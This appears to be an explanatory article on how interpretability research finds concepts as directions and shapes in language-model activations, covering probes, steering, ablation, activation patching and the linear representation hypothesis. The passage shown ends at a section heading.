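# How language models represent concepts geometrically: what interpretability research has found

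## What does it mean to say that a model represents a concept geometrically?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Each list can serve as the coordinates of a point, much as two numbers fix a place on a map, so the model's internal states form a space with distances, angles and directions. A model represents a concept geometrically when a distinction people can name, such as true versus false or Monday versus Tuesday, corresponds to a definite place, direction or shape in that space.

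Language models learn their concepts rather than having them programmed by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Interpretability research tries to find out what a model has learned, and mechanistic interpretability does so by studying the model's internal computations as well as its outputs.

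### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. Before a transformer processes the unfinished sentence "The day after Monday is", software splits it into tokens, the units of text that the model handles. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In this example, each of the five words is one token. The model looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. All rows in a given model have the same length, which ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

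Each row provides the initial values for a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at its position in the text. The residual stream passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model), each of which reads from it and adds to it.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. At the start, the list at "is" contains nothing about Monday, because it came straight from the table. An attention head computes a weight for "is" and for each earlier position, takes some information from each in proportion to its weight, and adds the mixture to the list at "is". After a few layers that list can carry traces of both "Monday" and "after". The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the list into a longer one, passes each entry (a neuron) through a nonlinear function, shrinks the result to the original length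 and adds it to the stream. A step of this kind could turn traces of "Monday" and "after" into a trace of "Tuesday". Leaving aside some rescaling, the whole layer comes to this:

new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

At any layer, the residual stream is the token's original row in the embedding table plus everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. The list of numbers at one layer and one token position is called an activation, and researchers look for concepts in these activations.

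After the last layer, the model turns the activation at "is" into a prediction of the next token. It computes a score for each token in the vocabulary using a second table, the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). If training has gone well, "Tuesday" gets most of the probability.

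### Vectors, directions and subspaces

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the operations that interpretability researchers use most. Let the activation be (3, 1, 2) and the direction of interest be (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one.

The dot product of the activation (3, 1, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. Because the direction has length one, 3.4 is how far the activation extends along it. If the direction stands for a concept, 3.4 measures how strongly the activation represents that concept. The unembedding also computes each token's score as a dot product, between the final activation and that token's column.

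Adding twice the direction to the activation gives (4.2, 1, 3.6) and raises the reading from 3.4 to 5.4. Subtracting 3.4 times the direction instead gives (0.96, 1, −0.72) and lowers the reading to zero. Researchers call it steering when they add a direction during a run to see how the output changes, and ablation when they remove it. A change along (0, 1, 0) would leave the reading at 3.4, because (0, 1, 0) is at a right angle to the direction. Two concepts whose directions are at right angles can therefore vary without changing each other's readings.

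Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on their directions, and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point opposite ways. The activation (3, 1, 2) has length 3.74, so its cosine similarity with the direction is about 0.91.

The multiples of one direction form a line through the origin, and the combinations of two independent directions form a plane through the origin. These lines and planes, and their higher-dimensional equivalents, are called subspaces. A concept that doesn't fit on a line may still fit in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the whole space.

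It makes sense to look for directions rather than single entries of the list, because a concept may lie along any direction in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the entire residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so no single entry has special standing. Individual neurons do have special standing, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

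### From word vectors to activations

The idea predates the transformer. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern across many units of a network and each unit takes part in many patterns. Arithmetic on such patterns became famous in 2013. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported that each relation between words had a characteristic offset, a vector that leads from one word to the other. The best-known example comes from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Similarly, "biggest" minus "big" plus "small" leads to "smallest". One of the paper's networks,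 trained only to predict the words around a given word, got 55% of the analogy questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar exactly right, choosing from a vocabulary of 82,000 words.

The arithmetic works less well than the example suggests. The standard program discards the words in the question before it searches for the nearest word. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed that rule in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, accuracy fell from 74% to 21%. The program then most often returned the second word of the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The offset pointed in a useful direction but was often too small to make another word nearer than "king". Accuracy also depends on the test. For GloVe, another set of word vectors, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites 75% accuracy on the usual analogies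 and less than 30% on a larger and more varied set.

These early vectors were also static, meaning that a word had the same vector in every sentence. A transformer's activations depend on context. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the vectors of the same words across many sentences in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors, and the vectors differed more between sentences in the upper layers. Among the most variable were those for "the", "of" and "to", which have few distinct meanings, so the models were not simply assigning each word one of a few sense vectors. In GPT-2's last layer, two randomly chosen words had a cosine close to 1, so a high cosine is evidence of similarity only when it exceeds the cosine between unrelated words.

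Because context changes how a language model represents "Monday", the concept has no single vector. Researchers have to say which model, layer and position in the text they mean, and over what range of texts the finding holds.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis descends from earlier work on word-vector offsets. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes it informally as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's space, then gives a formal version. If positive sentiment has such a direction, an activation from a glowing review should score high along it, and adding the direction to the model's activations during a run should make its text more positive. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Barez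 and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings rather than a law.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that even the informal version of the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A direction for reading a concept and a direction for adding it are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they respond differently to a change of units. Suppose someone doubles the first entry of every activation and adjusts the weights so that the model computes what it did before. The activation (3, 1, 2) becomes (6, 1, 2). To keep the reading at 3.4, the reading direction has to change from (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (0.3, 0, 0.8). The vector that raised the reading by two has to change from (1.2, 0, 1.6) to (2.4, 0, 1.6). The two directions were parallel before the change and no longer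 are, though the model behaves the same. A good direction for detecting a concept is therefore not necessarily a good one for changing it.

### Present, shaped, used

Statements such as "the model represents the day of the week" conflate three claims: that the activations contain this information, that the information has a particular shape there, and that the model uses it.

The weakest claim is that the day is present in the activations, meaning that someone could work it out from them. Researchers usually test this by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression, to read the concept from the activations.

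The shape of a representation is how its points are arranged. The seven days of the week might lie in order along a line, form a circle or sit at seven unrelated points, and a flexible enough probe could tell them apart in all three cases. A 2023 study of the board game Othello, recounted by Lee and colleagues, shows how easily researchers can mistake a linear representation of one concept for a nonlinear representation of a related one. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes, which can use only directions, on a small transformer that had learned from records of games. Probes for black and white pieces reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece", where "my" refers to the player about to move, reached 99%. The model still represented the colours, since they follow from whose piece it is and whose turn it is. But the player to move changes every turn,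 so no single direction separated black from white.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no accepted theory of how meaning is laid out in these spaces. It also treats the form of a representation and whether other models share it as separate questions.

To explain a model's behaviour, it matters most whether the model uses a piece of information, and this does not follow from the information being present in its activations. The transformer's design guarantees that some information goes unused. After the last layer, the activation at "Monday" may still reveal the day, but no attention step remains to carry that information to "is", where the model makes its prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in transformers that count objects in images, information can be decodable without affecting the answer,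 and can affect the answer while being hard to decode. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions that showed the objects, but swapping in activations from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, such swaps flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that models can encode properties of language that their training task did not require.

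Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Reading activations, with probes or similar tools, can help show whether a concept is present. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) stresses that probes detect correlations. For example, a probe trained to detect Monday may detect work instead if most of the Monday sentences in its training data are about work. Most probes also need labelled examples, so they can find only concepts that somebody thought to label.

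Researchers can also decompose activations, splitting them into parts first and then asking what each part represents. They hope to find features, the properties that the model encodes, whether or not people have a word for them. This can reveal shape, but there is usually more than one way to split an activation. For example, (3, 1, 2) equals 3.4 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + (0, 1, 0) − 1.2 × (−0.8, 0, 0.6), but it also equals 3 × (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1). To choose between such splits, researchers need a further assumption, commonly that only a few parts are active at once. This assumption matters even more if a model encodes more features than it has dimensions.

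Intervention directly tests whether a model uses a representation, by changing an activation during a run and observing the output, but it has its own limits. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that turns refusals on and off is not necessarily the only way the model encodes refusal. A weak effect is also hard to interpret. When researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the network can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs, so ablating a head that normally contributes a good deal can barely change the output.

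## How do researchers find a concept in the activations and test whether the model uses it?

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents grammatical number, the difference between "key" and "keys". They start with the concept and search the activations for it, an approach Sharkey and colleagues call concept-based interpretability. Grammatical number is a convenient example because it affects the model's output. After "The key next to the counter", a competent model predicts "is", and after "The keys next to the counter", it predicts "are".

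### From examples to a direction

Researchers first write pairs of texts that differ in the concept and, as far as possible, in nothing else. For grammatical number, "The key next to the counter" and "The keys next to the counter" make a good pair. "The key next to the counter" and "Dogs" make a bad one, because they also differ in topic and length, and a probe could pick up either difference. The researchers then run the model on many such texts and save the activation at one layer and one position, such as "counter", where the model predicts the verb. They label each activation 1 for plural or 0 for singular.

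A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. In the usual form, logistic regression, the probability that activation h comes from a plural sentence is

p(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w is the list of weights, w · h is a dot product, and b is a constant that shifts the threshold. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. In a made-up example where w is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and b is −2.4, the activation (3, 1, 2) gives a total of 3.4 − 2.4 = 1 and a probability of 0.73. Activations with a total of zero get a probability of 0.5 and form a flat boundary between the classes. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, and researchers treat it as the concept's direction.

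The other common method needs no training. The researchers average the plural activations, average the singular ones and subtract:

d = mean(plural) − mean(singular)

The two methods can give different directions for the same data. The difference of means points from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the classes, so it may give little weight to an activation entry whose average differs between the classes if that entry also varies widely within each class. The averaging method extends to concepts with many values. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) computed one average for each value of digits and other quantities in arithmetic. They kept the directions along which the averages varied more than they did in 99% of 1,000 random reshufflings of the labels.

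Researchers then test the probe on sentences they didn't use to fit it. If "key" occurs in both the fitting and test sentences, the probe may simply recognise the word, so a good test set contains new nouns and preferably new kinds of sentence.

### Why a successful probe proves little alone

A probe can be highly accurate because it learned the labels itself, even if the activations don't encode the concept. An activation often reveals which word it came from, so a powerful enough probe can memorize a label for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that links "walk" to the label "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

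Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects information in the activations or the probe's ability to memorise labels. In an invented example, a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy. The researchers then assign every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs, and train a second probe of the same design on these labels, which it can only memorise. If the second probe reaches 60%, selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 35 points. If it reached 93%, selectivity would be only 2 points, and the original 95% would be poor evidence about the activations.

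Hewitt and Liang tested probes for 45 parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons was about as accurate on the real labels (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second were 5.4 points more selective, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

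Critics soon questioned what the control task measures. In real language "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task therefore only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look unselective although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper explains that activations can themselves help with random labels, so the control score depends on them as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which accounts for the probe's effort as well as its accuracy. Selectivity works best as a warning. According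 to Barez and colleagues, a low value means that researchers cannot tell what the probe exploited, but it does not show that the information is absent.

Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. As one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

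Random labels cannot rule out that a probe is reading another property that correlates with the concept. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit could succeed by reading the 21. Kumar and colleagues studied 108 concepts in addition and multiplication, in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They could decode the concept in 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept. They then removed the directions of related concepts and checked whether the remaining activations still supported the shape they had found. In 81% of 1,330 cases, they attributed the shape to the related concepts. Their test was strict, because they credited a concept with its own shape only if the evidence for that shape grew after the removal. Even so, the results suggest that decoding a concept is weak evidence that the model represents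 that concept rather than a closely related one.

### Steering, ablation and erasure

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives a philosophical account in which a representation encodes information and thereby drives behaviour. Probes test only whether the information is encoded, so researchers use interventions to test whether the encoding drives behaviour.

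In steering they add a multiple of the concept's direction:

new h = h + α × d

The coefficient α sets the strength of the steering. Adding the plural direction to the activation at "counter" in a singular sentence should make the model more likely to predict "are" relative to "is". If it does, the direction affects the output. However, the model may never use that direction to track grammatical number in ordinary text, and a large α can produce activations that ordinary text would not.

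For a direction d of length one, ablation gives

new h = h − (d · h) × d

Removing a direction from an activation sets the reading along it to zero, which may itself be an unusual value. Kumar and colleagues instead replace the reading with its average over many examples, which removes only what distinguishes one example from another. If the model then confuses "is" and "are", it needed something in that direction. Because removing anything from an activation may do some harm, the effect has to be compared with that of removing random directions. Kumar and colleagues compared each ablation with the average effect of ablating five random subspaces of the same dimension. Ablating the subspaces that their probes had found lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. If an ablation has no effect, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because later parts of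 the network may compensate or the model may keep a second copy of the concept elsewhere.

Concept erasure is more thorough than ablating a particular direction because it aims to remove every trace of the concept that a linear probe could read. One procedure fits a probe, projects its direction out of the activations, and repeats both steps on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. The model then continues from the erased activations. If it still chooses the right verb, it did not need a linearly readable trace of grammatical number at that layer and position. It may have used a nonlinear trace, or a later attention step may have retrieved the number again from the word "keys". Erasure also removes any other information that shares directions with the concept, so a drop in performance may be due to the loss of a related concept.

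### Activation patching

Steering and ablation use values that the researchers choose. Activation patching takes them from another run of the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the procedure with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component, such as a layer of the residual stream or an attention head.
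2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
3. See whether the model now says "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If the model outputs "Paris" after the activation is copied into the second run, that activation carried information that matters for recalling the location. Repeating the procedure at every layer and position maps where that information travels. The copied activation is realistic because the model produced it, but its combination with the rest of the second run may not be. The main limitation is that the patch moves a whole activation, which carries much more than one concept. Here it may carry the city, the country, the landmark's name and the fact that the landmark is a tower.

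To test one direction, researchers copy only the reading along it. For a direction v of length one, patching from run A into run B gives

new h_B = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) × v

Suppose h_B is (3, 1, 2), the direction v is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the reading along v is 3.4 in run B and 1.4 in run A. Patching run A's reading into run B changes the activation to (1.8, 1, 0.4). Its reading is now 1.4, and its component perpendicular to v is unchanged.

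The direction can come from a probe, a difference of means, or distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the output the researchers want. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) stress in *Whose Effect Is It?* that probes and differences of means don't use the intervention's effect to choose a direction, so if the direction has a strong effect, the method didn't select for it. DAS usually optimizes for larger effects, and its directions often change the output more than copying the entire activation does. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a single direction just before the output shifted the choice between "terrible" and "great" for a film review three times as far as replacing the whole review did.

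Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole input instead of maximising the effect, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect therefore doesn't prove that researchers have isolated a concept more cleanly. Copying the whole activation gives them a reference for comparison without any training.

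### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that patching a direction can create a pathway the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. An input x sets the units to (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit does not affect the output, and the second is always zero.

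Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the diagonal between the first two units, the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, even though the patch does not change the third unit, through which the network passes its input. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to activate the second unit, which is normally inactive.

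Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence says that Mary and John visited a store and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass along which of the two names comes first, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. But the team used DAS to find a direction among that MLP's neurons that seemed to carry this information. Patching the direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching all the neurons slightly increased it. When the team removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. The same test on a direction in the residual stream reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, where values above 100% mean that the average preference reversed.

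In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) deny that these are illusions. Activations vary in many directions, including some that later weights partly ignore, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a genuine representation should avoid those. They also argue that the proposed test rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit clearly carries the signal, but they calculate that removing the part of its direction that the output ignores lowers the patch's result from 5 to 1.8. The result is lower because the shortened direction is not rescaled. Rescaled to length one, it gives 5 again, but so does what remains of the suspicious diagonal, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network.

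Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The result of patching the whole MLP is more telling, because it lacks the effect that patching the direction has. This is true whether the direction activates a dormant pathway or separates two parts that normally cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues treat as equivalent descriptions.

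Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the problem can occur without ignored or silent directions. They invented a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They still found a linear map in Pythia-1b under which patching the subject's gender changed the verb form the model preferred. The map combined a direction that separated men from women with another that switched the verb between singular and plural. The model may use both directions for other purposes.

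The same team found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, where patching a supposed "carry the one" variable changed the tens digit of a sum as intended. Ablating the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely needed them, unless other parts compensated. The maps worked on examples held out from training, so ordinary testing on new data would not have exposed the spurious cases, but plotting the activations did. For genuine subject-verb agreement, plural sentences already lay in the region where the model outputs "are". In the spurious cases, one direction separated the sentences and a perpendicular one separated the outputs. The team suspects that steering could mislead in the same way if a probe's direction happens to move an unrelated output.

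### The non-linear representation dilemma

All these methods look for lines and flat subspaces. A model might encode some concepts in other ways, so researchers also search with more flexible maps. They usually use causal abstraction, a framework for comparing a network with a short algorithm that might describe what it does. For the sentences about Mary and John, the algorithm could have one variable for the order of the names. Researchers train an invertible function, called an alignment map, that converts activations into new coordinates, some of which are meant to hold this variable. They replace the values of those coordinates with values from another run, convert the result back into activations and let the model continue. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

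Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the maps are unrestricted. Any algorithm can then be matched to any network that solves the task, provided that the network is large enough, different inputs always produce different activations, and every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. An activation that identifies its input contains everything needed to compute the algorithm's variable, so a flexible enough map can do that computation itself and then map the result to an activation that leads to the required output.

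The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. In untrained Pythia models, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on the sentences with two names. For the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, a sufficiently complex map stayed close to perfect accuracy throughout training, while linear maps approached it only as the model learned the task. This intuitively favours linear maps, but the authors say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss concepts encoded in other ways, but without that restriction they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

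Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this to an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived map between its activations and the algorithm's variables, since researchers can use the map to control the output. But they deny that this explains much, because in their view a good explanation predicts what the system will do in new circumstances. For example, suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces.

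A result from Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports this reply. Their maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences contained names absent from training. A demanding test of generalisation can therefore expose a map that has memorised its training data. Restricting the search to linear maps does not rule out spurious findings, since the spurious link between gender and verbs was linear.

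### The standard of evidence

Kumar and colleagues propose that researchers report four verdicts instead of a single probe accuracy: whether the concept is decodable, what shape it has, whether the shape belongs to that concept, and whether the output depends on it. In a convincing case for grammatical number, for example, a probe would read number correctly for new nouns in new kinds of sentence, and do much better than on control labels. If the claim is about a line or a circle, that shape would fit better than the alternatives. The probe's reading would still follow number when related properties, such as the topic or the number of objects mentioned, stay fixed. Patching the direction would change the verb, and researchers would compare this effect with that of copying the whole activation. Ablating the direction would harm verb agreement more than ablating random directions does, and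 leave unrelated abilities mostly intact.

Researchers can also use a model's mistakes to test whether it uses a direction. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for representation: the internal state carries information about a property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. If a model wrongly writes "are" after a singular subject, and it uses a direction for grammatical number, the activation along that direction should often indicate a plural subject.

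Few findings will pass every test. In the arithmetic study, 46 of 1,330 cases met all four of Kumar and colleagues' criteria, a count they consider conservative because each criterion has a strict threshold. A finding that passes only some of the tests supports a narrower claim. Successful steering alone, for example, is evidence that researchers have found a way to change the output.

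## Are concepts stored as directions?

If a direction for grammatical number passed all these tests, it would support the linear representation hypothesis for that one concept. The hypothesis is about concepts in general. Researchers have stated it in terms of parallel offsets between word pairs, directions for reading a concept, and vectors for changing it. Park and colleagues define "concept" in a way that lets them prove how these versions relate.

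### One concept, two vectors

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as any aspect of the output that can change while everything else stays fixed. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so they form a counterfactual pair for the concept male⇒female, where the arrow points to the value treated as positive. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary regardless of the other's value. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because a word cannot switch from English to both languages at once.

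The account covers the model's last step, the dot product between the final activation λ and each token's column γ in the unembedding matrix. Activations and columns belong to different spaces, and a concept has a vector in each.

In the space of output words, the concept's vector is the direction that its word pairs share. If γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector, γ_W, then γ_W represents male⇒female. This vector acts as a probe. Softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores:

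log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = α (λ · γ_W)

Here α is a positive number that depends on the word pair. The log odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore proportional to the activation's dot product with γ_W, as in a logistic regression probe. Unlike a trained probe, γ_W does not pick up concepts that merely correlate with the target.

Park and colleagues compare the activations for contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," which differ in the odds of a female word but not in the odds for any separable concept. The steering vector, λ_W, is the direction these differences in activation share. They prove that its dot product with γ_W is positive, while its dot product with the word vector of every separable concept is zero. Adding λ_W to the activation therefore raises the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the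 odds of "roi" against "king".

The theorems assume that such vectors exist. To test this, Park and colleagues took 27 concepts, including verb endings, capital cities and translations, and looked for their vectors in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. For each concept, they left out one word pair at a time, averaged the differences between the two words' vectors in the remaining pairs, and checked whether the left-out pair's difference pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the average much better than random word pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, as in "bus" and "seats".

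The vectors also behaved as the theorems predict. The French⇒Spanish vector distinguished French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male⇒female vector did not. Adding the male⇒female steering vector after the prompt "Long live the" moved "queen" to the top of the model's predictions and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

### Why ordinary cosine can mislead

Training does not determine the cosine similarity between two concept directions, which researchers often use to judge whether the concepts are related. Suppose that the vectors for gender and French in a two-dimensional space of output words are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. The activation (2, 3) has dot products of 2 and 5 with these vectors. Subtracting the second entry of every word vector from its first turns the two concept vectors into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the first entry of every activation to its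 second compensates for this change, and turns (2, 3) into (2, 5). The dot products are still 2 and 5, and every token keeps its score, so the model makes the same predictions even though the cosine is now 0.

Park and colleagues therefore look for a way of measuring angles that reflects meaning. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. To find one, they assume that if someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French reveals almost nothing about whether it is male or female. Under this assumption, one suitable choice is

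⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is a matrix that records how the entries of the word vectors vary together across the vocabulary. The formula amounts to stretching and squeezing the space until the word vectors vary equally in all directions, an operation called whitening, and then taking an ordinary dot product. In the whitened space, a concept's reading vector and steering vector coincide. The choice is partly arbitrary, because the assumptions leave one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set them all to one and say they have no principle for doing so.

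Ordinary cosine similarity is more misleading in some models than in others. In LLaMA-2, it was near zero for most separable concepts, as it should be. However, it made frequent⇒infrequent look similar to many unrelated concepts, and English⇒French look unrelated to French⇒German. In Google's small Gemma-2B model, it failed to reflect meaning at all, while the causal inner product still worked. The theory does not cover the middle layers, where researchers do most of their probing and steering.

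### Places and dates

Two October 2023 papers co-written by Max Tegmark argued that models store concepts as directions in their middle layers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Fenway Park" through the LLaMA-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token. They also trained probes to predict the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. Each of their six datasets had about 20,000 to 40,000 entries.

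The table gives their results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² is the share of the variation in coordinates or dates that a probe explains for names outside its training data. The error for a name is the share of names that the probe places closer to that name's true location or date than it places the name itself, so chance is 0.5.

| Dataset | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Error, normal test | Error, whole block held out |
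|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, which suggests that the information about place and time in the activations can be read out linearly. But Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a probe could also get such results if the model encoded only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude and add up the results. It would then put every place at the centre of its country, and the resulting map would come from the probe's training labels, not from the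 model.

Gurnee and Tegmark left out one block of data at a time, such as a country, a US state or a decade, and tested the probe on the missing block. For world places, the error more than doubled but stayed well below the level expected by chance. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. For dates, leaving out a block made little difference. If the model had an unrelated direction for each decade, the probe could not have placed a missing one, so the result favours an ordered representation of time. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this evidence weak, because a hierarchy of overlapping yes-or-no features could produce the same result.

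They also found individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probes. One neuron's activity in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. These neurons make it more plausible that the model uses the information, although the researchers did not determine how.

A linear probe can predict dates well even when the dates do not lie along a line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) re-examined the release dates in the 7-billion-parameter model and found several different functions of the date that a linear probe could read. Together, these functions trace out a curve. Days of the week are a clearer case of a concept that one direction cannot capture, because they form a circle.

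### True and false statements

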